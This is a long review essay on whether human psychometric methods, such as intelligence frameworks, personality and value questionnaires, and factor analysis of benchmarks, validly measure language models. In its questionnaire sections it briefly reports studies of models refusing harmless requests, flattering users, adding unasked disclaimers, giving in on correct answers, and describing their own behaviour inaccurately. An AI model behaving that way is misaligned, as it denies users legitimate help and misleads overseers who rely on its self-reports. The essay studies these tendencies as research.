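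*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets a model make up for the complete lack of one ability with exceptional skill in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. The psychologist Alison Gopnik raises a more general difficulty in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* She argues that some abilities conflict with each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. If models face similar trade-offs, the best system for a particular job may not be the one with the highest total.

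The list may also leave out something important. In the LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi*, the writer asks a model whether a change it has just made was a good idea, and it replies, in effect, "absolutely not". An intelligent hairdresser, the writer says, wouldn't cut your hair as you asked and only then tell you that it looked awful. The writer finds it hard to say exactly what ability is missing, which makes it hard to test for.

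From Freiesleben's point of view, the main weakness is that Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed the list of human abilities without testing how those abilities are related in models. Their two models are too few to test this, because any two scores that both change between them will be perfectly correlated. GPT-5's 7% for reasoning therefore summarizes how it did on certain tasks, but doesn't show that reasoning is related to other abilities in a model the way it is in a person.

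Google DeepMind published a similar scheme in March 2026. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their scheme covers ten faculties, including attention, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and social cognition. They want to give AI systems and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school the same tasks, instructions and tools. A system would get a separate score for each faculty, showing the percentage of these adults it beats. The tasks would be kept private to prevent memorisation, and independent auditors would check them.

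Comparing models with real people would make the scores easier to interpret. A model in the 80th percentile for attention has done better than 80% of the sample on those tasks, regardless of how anyone would weight the scores. But this doesn't establish that the tasks measure attention in the model, which is still a question of measurement invariance. The scheme is also mostly a plan. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and there are few good tests of attention, learning, metacognition or social cognition. According to *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), Google DeepMind launched a public competition to create some.

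### Methods from research on infants and animals

Psychologists who study infants and animals can't ask them to explain their answers or assume that they think like human adults. They usually investigate one ability at a time and look for other explanations of what they see. Evaluators can adopt this approach without assuming that the CHC hierarchy applies to models. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recommends it in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her 2025 NeurIPS keynote.

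Her first example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. He could do it even when his trainer was away, and in 1904 an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

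A dispute about infants shows how long it can take to find the right explanation. In a 2007 study, infants watched a puppet try to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and, in another scene, a different character pushed it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants preferred helpful behaviour. Their controls included a check that infants didn't simply prefer upward movement. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. When it bounced in both scenes, the infants chose each character about half the time. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes may have made the climber's goal harder to see. In 2024, a study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

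Mitchell's group looked for other explanations of models' success on ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles that test simple concepts such as inside and outside. The group gave three models the puzzles as grids of numbers and asked for the answer and the rule behind it. When people answered correctly, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with only about 70% for the models. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, OpenAI's o3 ignored orientation and gave an incorrect rule that happened to produce the right answer.

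A model's stated rule doesn't prove how it found the answer, though the rules almost always matched the models' answers. An evaluator who counted only correct answers would have overestimated how well these models understood the concepts when the tasks used numbers, but might have underestimated it when they used images. The models did badly with images, but they sometimes stated the right rule and failed to apply it because they had misjudged the size of the grid.

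*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives a similar example with dogs. In early experiments, researchers put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen and left the reward there. Dogs often failed to find it, so the researchers concluded that dogs don't understand that hidden objects still exist. Later research found that the container had distracted the dogs, and other tests suggest that they do understand. Language models have a comparable difficulty with large numbers because they process text in chunks. They do much better at arithmetic when researchers reduce this problem.

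Evaluators may also need to give a system some practice before a test. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) describes a virtual world for running animal experiments on AI systems. Animals in these experiments already know how to walk around obstacles and push things, but an AI system may not. The environment therefore includes a playground where systems can learn these skills first.

### When models fail or succeed in unfamiliar ways

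Researchers often warn against anthropomorphism, but *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that they neglect the opposite mistake of overlooking abilities a model does have. The paper distinguishes performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, what it could do under ideal conditions. A student's exam result can misrepresent their competence if they cheated or were nervous. AI researchers often point out that a model may have passed a test without the competence it was meant to measure, but they less often consider that a model may have failed despite having it.

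One way to test a model's grammar is to ask it whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence. Another is to check which sentence it assigns a higher probability. Millière and Rathkopf report that the second method often gives better results. A model can evidently be sensitive to the grammar without being good at answering questions about it. In another case, people seemed better than models at complicated nested sentences, but only the people had been trained on the task. After being given a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

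It is harder to decide what counts as an unfair obstacle when researchers disagree about the ability itself. In one kind of analogy puzzle, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver has to work out how *pqrs* should change. Martha Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT models did much worse than people when the alphabet was reordered, and took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to make analogies. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting letter positions, which the models were bad at.

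An evaluator could test this by giving a model a tool that counts for it. If the model then solved the puzzles, counting was probably the obstacle. Without tests like this, people who believe in a model's abilities could explain away any failure. Millière and Rathkopf suggest checking whether the failure comes from a part of the system that plays no role when the system succeeds, but this usually requires looking inside the model. A customer who will use the model without the tool still needs to know that it fails.

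Millière and Rathkopf also criticise what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it uses a different method from people. Suppose a model adds numbers by an unfamiliar method. If it has only memorised a table of sums, it will fail on sums that aren't in the table. There are about eight quadrillion pairs of eight-digit numbers, far too many to memorise, so a model that reliably adds such pairs must have a more general method and can therefore add, even if people do it differently.

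Researchers can also set the human standard too high, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting a model to make almost no grammatical mistakes before crediting it with human-like competence, while ignoring the mistakes people make.

One argument for starting from human theories is that evaluators have no other standard, because human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learned from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf agree that evaluators have to start with human abilities, but as a guide to what to look for, not a requirement. The guide still affects what evaluators find. CHC theory describes differences between people, so it is unlikely to include a weakness that people don't have, such as doing worse when the correct answer is improbable text.

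Millière and Rathkopf expect that studying models may eventually lead researchers to new categories designed for machine intelligence. Sühr and colleagues want to look for them from the start. If Millière and Rathkopf are right, evaluators who begin with human theories could end up with similar constructs and would also know which human expectations had failed. That would help them warn the hospital manager about what not to expect from a model that "reasons" well.

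## What models' answers to human questionnaires measure

The most direct way to test whether a human instrument works on AI systems is to give it to some and check the results as psychologists would for people. Researchers have often done this with questionnaires about personality, values and attitudes, which are short, well studied in people and easy to give to a language model as text. The models' answers nearly always yield scores, but researchers disagree about whether the scores reveal anything about a model beyond how it fills in questionnaires.

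### Results in favour

Gregory Serapio-García and colleagues ran one of the largest favourable studies. They gave two Big Five questionnaires to 18 language models, administering more than half a million items in total. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the largest models' trait scores correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90 with established human benchmarks. When Serapio-García's team changed the personality described in the prompt, the text the model then wrote also changed in the expected way.

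Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* that the questionnaire was highly reliable and valid for 8 of the 18 models. Calculating correlations requires respondents who differ, so the researchers added a random set of persona descriptions to the prompts, using each description to create a new respondent from the same model.

If the prompt describes a shy person, a model trained on a lot of writing about shy people can fill in two extraversion questionnaires to match and then write something that sounds shy. The study is therefore good evidence that large models have learned which human traits and habits go together, but much weaker evidence about what a model is like when the prompt doesn't assign it a personality.

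Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, also needed respondents who differed. They report that a model's answers changed little when they varied its random seed or its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Their survey had 13 statements about Amazon's product recommendations, covering how useful and easy to use they are and whether the respondent will keep buying from Amazon. To vary the responses, a program began each run by picking one statement and giving it a random answer from 1 to 7. The model then answered the other 12 in random order, seeing all the earlier answers each time. The team did this 500 times with each of four older models and also surveyed 248 shoppers.

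Most of the results look good by the usual standards, and only LLaMA-2 fell below them, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.41 for purchase intentions. Alpha measures how closely the answers on a scale correlate. It was between 0.91 and 0.96 for GPT-4o and between 0.83 and 0.86 for people. GPT-4o's answers about usefulness and ease of use explained 44.3% of the variance in its purchase intentions, compared with 59.9% for people.

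But the method could produce these results even if the models had no attitude to Amazon. A model that keeps its answers consistent will give "interesting" a high mark if its random first answer was a 7 for "enjoyable", and a low mark if it was a 1. Li and colleagues also use "predictive validity" to mean how well some answers predict others in the same survey, not how well they predict what anyone buys. One important difference between the models and the shoppers was that ease of use was the stronger predictor of the shoppers' intentions (0.65, against 0.22 for usefulness), while usefulness was the stronger predictor in all four models. Li and colleagues still count this as a match because all the relationships were positive and statistically significant.

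Research on values offers better evidence, because the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory makes a testable prediction. It arranges ten basic values by how compatible their motives are, so neighbouring values should go together and distant ones should conflict. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) compared three ways of scoring 17 models: ordinary questionnaires, an existing benchmark, and a method that uses a language model to find expressions of value in free text. The scores from free text largely reproduced Schwartz's pattern. The questionnaire scores did not, even after the researchers centred them to reduce the effect of response biases.

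This suggests that the format matters. But the language model that scores the text has also learned from human writing about values, so some of the pattern may come from that model. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) built a set of values specifically for models and found a looser match. "Social responsibility" correlated at 0.65 with Schwartz's benevolence, but the correlations between "rationality" and his values were all below 0.5.

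The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes the typical result of value tests as a "superficially coherent prosocial profile". Models tend to favour benevolence and security and to reject power and achievement. A company that trains its model to sound considerate would get this profile whether or not the model behaves considerately when people use it.

### High consistency without the expected structure

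Early criticism of personality tests for models focused on whether the answers were consistent with each other. In 2023, Florian Dorner, Tom Sühr and two colleagues gave the Big Five Inventory-2 to three language models. According to Contreras's summary, the models tended to agree with both items and their opposites, which shifted their answers by up to 1.5 points. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the example of a model that agrees with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

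The models' answers also didn't show the five traits. When people take the test, items for the same trait correlate more strongly with each other than with items for other traits, so the table of correlations has five blocks. The models' answers produced no such blocks, and the five-trait statistical model fitted them very badly, even though Cronbach's alpha was sometimes acceptable.

Both can be true because alpha depends only on the number of items, k, and their average correlation, r. In its standardised form:

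alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose a questionnaire has 12 items for agreeableness and 12 for conscientiousness, and every item correlates at 0.3 with every other item, including those for the other trait. Each scale then has an alpha of 12 × 0.3 / (1 + 11 × 0.3), or about 0.84, which most psychologists would accept. But nothing in the answers separates the two traits. A tendency to give the more flattering answer could produce this pattern if it were stronger in some completed questionnaires than in others.

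Later work found similar problems. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) describes a study by Sanne Peereboom and colleagues in which the factors in models' answers mostly reflected whether agreeing with an item raised or lowered the score, rather than what the item was about.

Newer models may be less prone to agree with everything than the 2023 models were. In Contreras's 2026 questionnaire, positively and negatively worded items for the same factor differed by at most 0.22 points. The items were different, so the comparison with 1.5 is only rough. Even if newer models do contradict themselves less, that doesn't show what their answers reflect.

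### One component across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires to find what their answers have in common. The questionnaires covered subjects including personality, empathy, anxiety, values and well-being, and each request contained one item. They summarised each model's answers to each questionnaire as a single score, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most.

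The first component explained 47.1% of the variance in the 45 scores, and the second explained 12.0%. If the 45 scores were unrelated, each component would explain about 2% on average. Thirty-two of the scores had a correlation with the first component stronger than 0.5, either positive or negative.

Models that score higher on what the researchers call the Pinocchio dimension are readier to agree with statements about feelings, bodily sensations and other inner experiences. Cohere's Command-R7B had the highest score, 8.05, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest, −10.34. Models from the same company could score very differently, and OpenAI's standard GPT-5.4 scored 1.42.

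The team supported this interpretation in two ways. First, it asked the models to answer as a typical human would. On some items, such as those about mental imagery and inner speech, the models disagreed much less when playing a human than when answering without a role. A score that gave more weight to these items correlated at 0.86 with the component. These results make sense if the models have similar ideas of what people experience but differ in what they claim for themselves.

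Second, three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties. Models that scored higher on the component tended to give higher answers to items about inner life and lower answers to socially desirable items. When the researchers analysed all six properties together, social desirability had the stronger effect (−0.41, compared with 0.23 for inner life). The component therefore also reflects how much a model tends to give answers that make it look good.

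The students' six ratings explained 22.1% of the variation in how closely items followed the component, which is not a share of the differences between models. Some of the remaining variation may be noise. Only nine models answered every item of one anxiety questionnaire, and only two completed a questionnaire about coping with stress. Results for these questionnaires mean little by themselves, but a couple of questionnaires out of 45 couldn't have produced such a large component.

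The study didn't give the same 45 questionnaires to people, so it doesn't show how large a shared component would be in humans. Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that the models' shared component comes from the later stages of training, when companies teach models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. They acknowledge that they haven't tested this, and that the large differences between models from the same company are evidence against companies aiming for a particular position.

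Even so, the finding makes individual scores hard to interpret. The score the researchers derived from an empathy questionnaire correlated at 0.95 with the component, so the two share about 89% of their variance. A model that scores higher than another may just be more willing to say that it has feelings, rather than more empathetic. Plisiecki and colleagues warn that this willingness isn't evidence that a model has feelings.

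### Whether self-descriptions predict behaviour

A score that predicts what a model will do can be useful even if nobody is sure what it measures. When a Big Five score fails to predict a model's behaviour, models may be describing themselves inaccurately, or the Big Five may be the wrong traits for describing them.

Contreras tried to separate these explanations by writing 300 items about behaviour that researchers had already seen vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests, flattering users and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. The answers to the 240 agree/disagree items produced five factors, none of which closely matched a Big Five trait. Each factor had an alpha of at least 0.93, and the loadings were almost the same in the first and second halves of the runs.

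Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary requests. Three language models rated all the replies on the five factors, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows how well different scores for the same models agreed.

| Factor | What a high score means | Self-description and human ratings | AI ratings and human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
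| Deference | stays within the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | adds preambles, disclaimers and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Noise in the human ratings limited how high any correlation with them could be, but for the five factors that limit was between 0.55 and 0.78, far above the observed 0.09. The mismatch between models' answers and people's ratings is clearest for guardedness, because people rated it most consistently. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly below average on guardedness by its own answers, but people rated it far above average. Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below average by its own answers, and people rated it slightly above.

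Counting words gave a similar result without any raters. Models that described themselves as verbose wrote only slightly more than the others (a correlation of 0.12).

These results make it hard to explain the gap by human traits alone, since the items concerned things that language models do. One weakness of this argument is that Contreras derived the factors from the models' descriptions of themselves, so the factors may not capture the main ways in which the models' behaviour differs. But the human and AI raters broadly agreed about four of the factors, so the models' behaviour did differ in ways that accurate self-descriptions could have matched.

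The results from 25 models make a strong average relationship unlikely, since the 95% confidence interval for the average of 0.09 runs from −0.07 to 0.18. The sample is too small to settle how strong the relationship is for each factor. For verbosity, the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so self-descriptions could be useless or quite informative. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Several of the 25 also come from the same company and probably share training data, so they amount to fewer than 25 independent cases. The verbosity factor itself changed considerably when OpenAI's four models were left out. The results could also depend on the choice of the 20 requests.

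The models' self-descriptions of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with AI ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. A developer who used only AI raters to validate the questionnaire would have thought that this part of it worked. The difference between the two correlations was only just statistically significant, but it is a reason to include some human raters.

### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

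A misleading questionnaire could do more damage if a company used it to check a model for prejudice. Jung and colleagues gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, and compared the results with the models' behaviour on related tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people who were moving house, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

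The tests related to each other roughly as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). This is weak evidence because, with only 17 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to almost 0.8. The correlation also can't show that the tests measure prejudice, because scores would rise and fall together if the same response tendency affected both tests, as Plisiecki and colleagues' results suggest it could.

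The tests did not predict the models' behaviour. Test scores had at best a weak positive correlation with behaviour in the related task. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that scored as less prejudiced tended to show more bias in the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but its letters for women contained many words such as "warm" and "generous". Research on people has linked such language to hiring discrimination.

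One objection is that the tasks and tests measure different things. The sexism test has items such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men", while the researchers scored the letters by counting stereotypically male and female words. A model could reject the statement and still write letters with stereotyped wording learned from its training data. That would explain the result, but it would also mean that a company couldn't use the test to check whether its model's letters are fair. A stronger objection is that Jung and colleagues used only one task for each test, and a different task might have given a better result.

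The researchers think the wording of the questions may be part of the problem. A direct question about women or Black people could trigger safety training that a request to write a letter doesn't. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the items on the sexism test. Most models were more consistent when they reworded the items instead, and the models' consistency was usually within the range of the 150 people who answered both versions.

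### Models that imitate particular people

Some researchers give models questionnaires to learn about people. A polling company, for example, might describe a voter to a model and ask how that voter would answer. The model doesn't need to have opinions of its own for this to work. The company can check the method by asking real voters the same questions. No such check exists for a claim about the model's own personality, because there is no person whose answers the model's answers should match.

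For Lin, claims that a model can simulate people need different evidence from claims about the model itself. A model can simulate people well even if it has no personality. If it does have stable habits, they may make it worse at imitating other people.

Measurement invariance, the requirement that a test work the same way in each group, matters here because researchers want to use simulated answers in place of real ones. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) sets out four increasingly strict checks for comparing the two. Configural invariance means only that the same items go with the same traits. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, and residual invariance adds equal amounts of error. Lin requires at least scalar invariance, or its equivalent for answers on a rating scale, to compare people's average scores directly with models'.

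In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested whether simulated answers meet such standards. A digital twin here is a language model that receives a person's earlier survey answers and must answer new questions as that person would. In two studies of the Big Five personality traits, the researchers compared twins from four models with the people they imitated, varying how much information the models received.

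In the first study, one model always reproduced the expected grouping of items into five traits, and the others did so in some conditions. But no comparison with people achieved metric invariance, and more than half the items had significantly different loadings. In the second study, fewer than half the items had significantly different loadings, which the researchers count as partial metric invariance. The human answers in that study didn't divide neatly into the five traits either, so they were a less clear standard for comparison.

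More information helped if it was relevant. Twins built from answers related to the Big Five did nearly as well as twins built from everything the researchers had, and better than twins built from demographic facts such as age and sex. But even good predictions didn't produce full invariance. People and their twins could get similar openness scores from different combinations of answers, and a researcher who studied the twins might find relationships that don't hold for people.

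The twins also varied too little. They were better at reproducing the overall pattern of one person's answers than at showing how people differ on a particular question. In another of Zhang and Ma's tests, 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins refused a vaccine when asked about it, depending on the model, while about 45% of people typically do. Correcting the twins' scores with a sample of real answers improved some results but didn't restore the differences between individuals.

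A digital twin could also do better on a famous questionnaire because the model has memorised answers to it. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing 1,323 people with their twins on a scale that wasn't available when the model was trained. Researchers who want to replace human respondents with twins need this kind of test for each new use, since a twin that predicts personality well may predict reactions to a vaccine poorly.

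### An absent trait or the wrong format

One of two common explanations for why questionnaires fail to describe models themselves is that models don't have the traits being measured. Lin points out that human anxiety presupposes a lasting self, a sense of time and a body that threats can harm, none of which anyone has established in current language models. An item such as "I worry about the future" would then have what Sühr and colleagues call construct mismatch, which rewording can't fix.

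The other explanation is that models do have stable tendencies, but agree/disagree questions detect them poorly. Besides the results with reversed answer options, the best evidence for this comes from Contreras, who also wrote items that describe a situation and list four things the model could do. Scores on these items were almost unrelated to scores on the agree/disagree items about the same tendencies (an average correlation of −0.07). In another study that Contreras cites, the model Mixtral scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on a questionnaire and 5 out of 5 when responding to a described situation.

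A model's scores could change with the questionnaire's format either because some formats may miss a stable tendency, or because the model has no such tendency and each format picks up different quirks of wording. Researchers therefore need to compare the scores from each format with the model's behaviour, and check whether that behaviour is consistent enough to count as a trait.

Suppose researchers choose to study deference, meaning that a model gives in when a user disputes its correct answer. They could take at least 50 models from many developers and count how often each gives in during two very different kinds of work, such as answering medical questions and reviewing software. For the same situations, they would then ask each model to rate a statement about itself, choose between described actions, and explain in its own words what it would do. The table shows what the main results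 would mean.

| Do models that give in more in one kind of work also do so in the other? | Do answers to questions predict who gives in? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | There is no general trait of deference |
| Yes | Only in some formats | The other formats were wrong |
| Yes | Not in any format tested | The trait exists, but models don't describe it accurately |

The researchers could add a causal test by training copies of one model to give in more or less often. If the copies' scores on a deference questionnaire don't change with their behaviour, the questionnaire is measuring something other than deference.

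*STONIC* (2026) uses part of this design to study values. It presents the same 5,144 situations to 35 model configurations in three formats: the model rates its agreement, chooses between options or responds freely. Using the same situations in each format avoids a problem in Contreras's comparison, where the two kinds of item differed in content as well as format. The design would still need a comparison with the models' behaviour in ordinary use, because a free response to a described situation is not the same as that behaviour.

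Contreras's results fit the third row of the table best, at least for guardedness. People could see differences between the models, but the models' descriptions of themselves didn't match those differences, even though the items were about the behaviour of language models. It is less certain that guardedness is a general trait, because Contreras checked the consistency of the human ratings by randomly dividing each model's ratings in half, so both halves could include ratings of the same reply. Putting different requests in each half would be a better test. The data are public, so anyone could run it, but with only about 12 rated replies per model the result would be imprecise.

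## Whether benchmark scores reveal underlying abilities

When a model describes itself in a questionnaire, its answers often don't match its behaviour. Benchmarks avoid this problem because they directly test behaviour evaluators care about, such as solving mathematics problems. The statistical models of social science may therefore work better on capabilities than on personality. Evaluators have a use for them because, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* points out, an AI system's average accuracy on a dataset reveals little about why it succeeds or how its abilities extend beyond the test.

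### Inferring an ability from correlated scores

Factor analysis of benchmarks treats language models as test-takers and benchmarks as test items. A researcher collects many models' scores, calculates how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates, and looks for a small number of latent variables, called factors, that would produce those correlations. Each benchmark has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the two are related, as the questionnaire item "I am talkative" has a loading on extraversion.

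Two mathematics benchmarks can correlate even if models have no distinct mathematical ability. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a University of Oxford master's thesis, that if the benchmarks do measure such an ability, their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on, say, history trivia. Suppose a researcher has two benchmarks for each subject, and each has a loading of 0.8 on the factor for its own subject. The two mathematics benchmarks then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while a mathematics benchmark and a history benchmark correlate at 0.64 times the correlation between the two factors. If the researcher finds a correlation of 0.32 between mathematics and history benchmarks, the factors correlate at 0.5, and mathematics looks like a partly separate ability. If she instead finds 0.64, the factors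 correlate perfectly, and she has no reason to distinguish mathematical ability from a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher estimates from the data which benchmarks load on which factors, then names the factors. In confirmatory factor analysis, she states in advance which benchmarks go with which ability and sets the other loadings to zero, so the data can refute her hypothesis.

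### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Factor analysis is easiest when every model has taken every test, which is uncommon in AI. Developers rarely run old models on new benchmarks, and new models get nearly everything right on old benchmarks. Educational researchers developed item response theory for a similar problem, comparing students who sat different exams. The research organisation Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

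Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation, in which C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the benchmark's slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Suppose the slope is 1 and a model has a capability (C) of 2. On a benchmark with a difficulty (D) of 1, C − D is 1 and the expected score is 73%. On one with a difficulty of 3, C − D is −1 and the expected score is 27%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is always 50%.

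Researchers can use the equation to compare models that have no benchmark in common. An old model that scores 50% on the easier benchmark has a capability of 1. A new model that scores 73% on the harder one has a capability of 4, and should score about 95% on the easier one. The comparison relies on scores from other models tested on both benchmarks, which show how much harder one is than the other.

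The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates the same difficulty, 145.4, for the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope (0.21, against 0.08). A model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better than WeirdML at separating models whose capability is near that difficulty, and worse at separating models far from it.

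Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the original method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores a complete table would contain. They then used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced these scores.

Only differences on the resulting scale are meaningful. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary, as is the size of a unit. Ho and colleagues fix both by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The current index assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, which does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. To make the numbers easier to interpret, Epoch AI also converts them into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

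### What the index predicts and what it leaves out

Ho and colleagues checked their capability estimates against METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models with known time horizons and tested it on the rest. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, explained 75%. FrontierMath scores explained 97%, but that figure is based on only about ten models and could be partly due to chance. Across the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%.

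The combined estimate therefore predicts a model's performance on METR's tasks better than most single benchmarks do. But METR's tasks are also an AI test. Newer models generally do better on both measures, so the two would correlate even if they had little else in common. A harder check would be to use the estimates to predict which of several models released in the same month has the longest time horizon.

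Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explained 81% of the variance on average. But on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. For a customer who wants a model to read maps, the separate scores would be more useful than the single number.

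The difficulty of very new benchmarks is also hard to estimate. If every model scores close to 0%, the equation can show that the benchmark is hard but not how hard, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

### How the mix of questions affects a score

In a simple average, MMLU's 1,763 law questions count almost six times as much as its 303 chemistry questions. Consider only these two subjects and two invented models:

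| Model | Law | Chemistry | Average over questions | Average over subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 75.6% | 65% |
| B | 60% | 90% | 64.4% | 75% |

Model A scores higher than Model B if every question counts equally, but lower if law and chemistry count equally. Because 85% of the questions are about law and 15% are about chemistry, a developer who raises a model's law score by 10 points raises its average over all questions by 8.5 points, while the same improvement in chemistry raises it by 1.5 points.

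Scores estimated with item response theory still depend on which benchmarks are included. If Epoch AI added ten coding benchmarks to its 41, models that are good at coding would probably score higher, even though the models hadn't changed. "General capability" on Epoch AI's scale means capability on the mix of benchmarks that people have built and run.

### Factor studies of language models

Kearns describes three earlier attempts to infer abilities from benchmark scores. Ryan Burnell and three colleagues published the first factor analysis of language models' capabilities in 2023. They used 29 models and 34 tasks from a collection called HELM, and found three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The statistical fit was poor (0.70 on an index where social scientists usually want at least 0.90), probably because the sample was small. Because there were fewer models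 than tasks, another sample could easily have produced different factors.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human abilities that Freiesleben recommends. They reduced 3,862 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, to 591 by removing near-duplicates, and specified in advance which tasks should go with which human ability. They couldn't get an acceptable fit this way. The model that fit had one factor combining reading and writing with domain knowledge, plus a general factor, which they called "Artificial General Ability", that loaded on every task. The general factor's average loading was 0.81, so it accounted for about two thirds of the variance (0.81² ≈ 0.66).

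This failure is evidence, though not decisive evidence, against applying the human theory to models unchanged. The leaderboard's creators did not write its tasks to measure those human abilities, so the tasks may have caused the failure.

To predict how future models would perform, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used principal component analysis to calculate capabilities from 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks. The first component explained about 80% of the variance, and the first three explained 96.7%. Their "observational scaling laws" use these capabilities where ordinary scaling laws use model size or training compute. Using scores from weaker models, they predicted stronger models' results on more complex tasks more accurately than with size or compute.

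Kearns objects that principal component analysis does not account for errors specific to one benchmark. If a benchmark's unusual formatting instructions confuse some models, the method counts the lost points as a lack of ability. Factor analysis has a separate error term for each benchmark, but the earlier factor studies left out model size, which strongly predicts scores.

Kearns therefore combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities" model. In it, a language model's abilities depend partly on the logarithm of its size (the number of parameters), and its scores depend on those abilities plus an error for each task. He tested this using the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 multiple-choice subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm.

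The structured version of factor analysis, which included each language model's size, did better than plain factor analysis on two measures that weigh a statistical model's fit against its complexity, but slightly worse on measures of fit alone. The improvement isn't surprising, because size was already known to predict scores.

Kearns then tested prediction. He left out one subtask at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing subtask to predict the highest 20%. The average errors, on a transformed scale where lower is better, were:

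- 1.156 for structured capabilities
- 1.473 for observational scaling laws
- 3.561 for size alone

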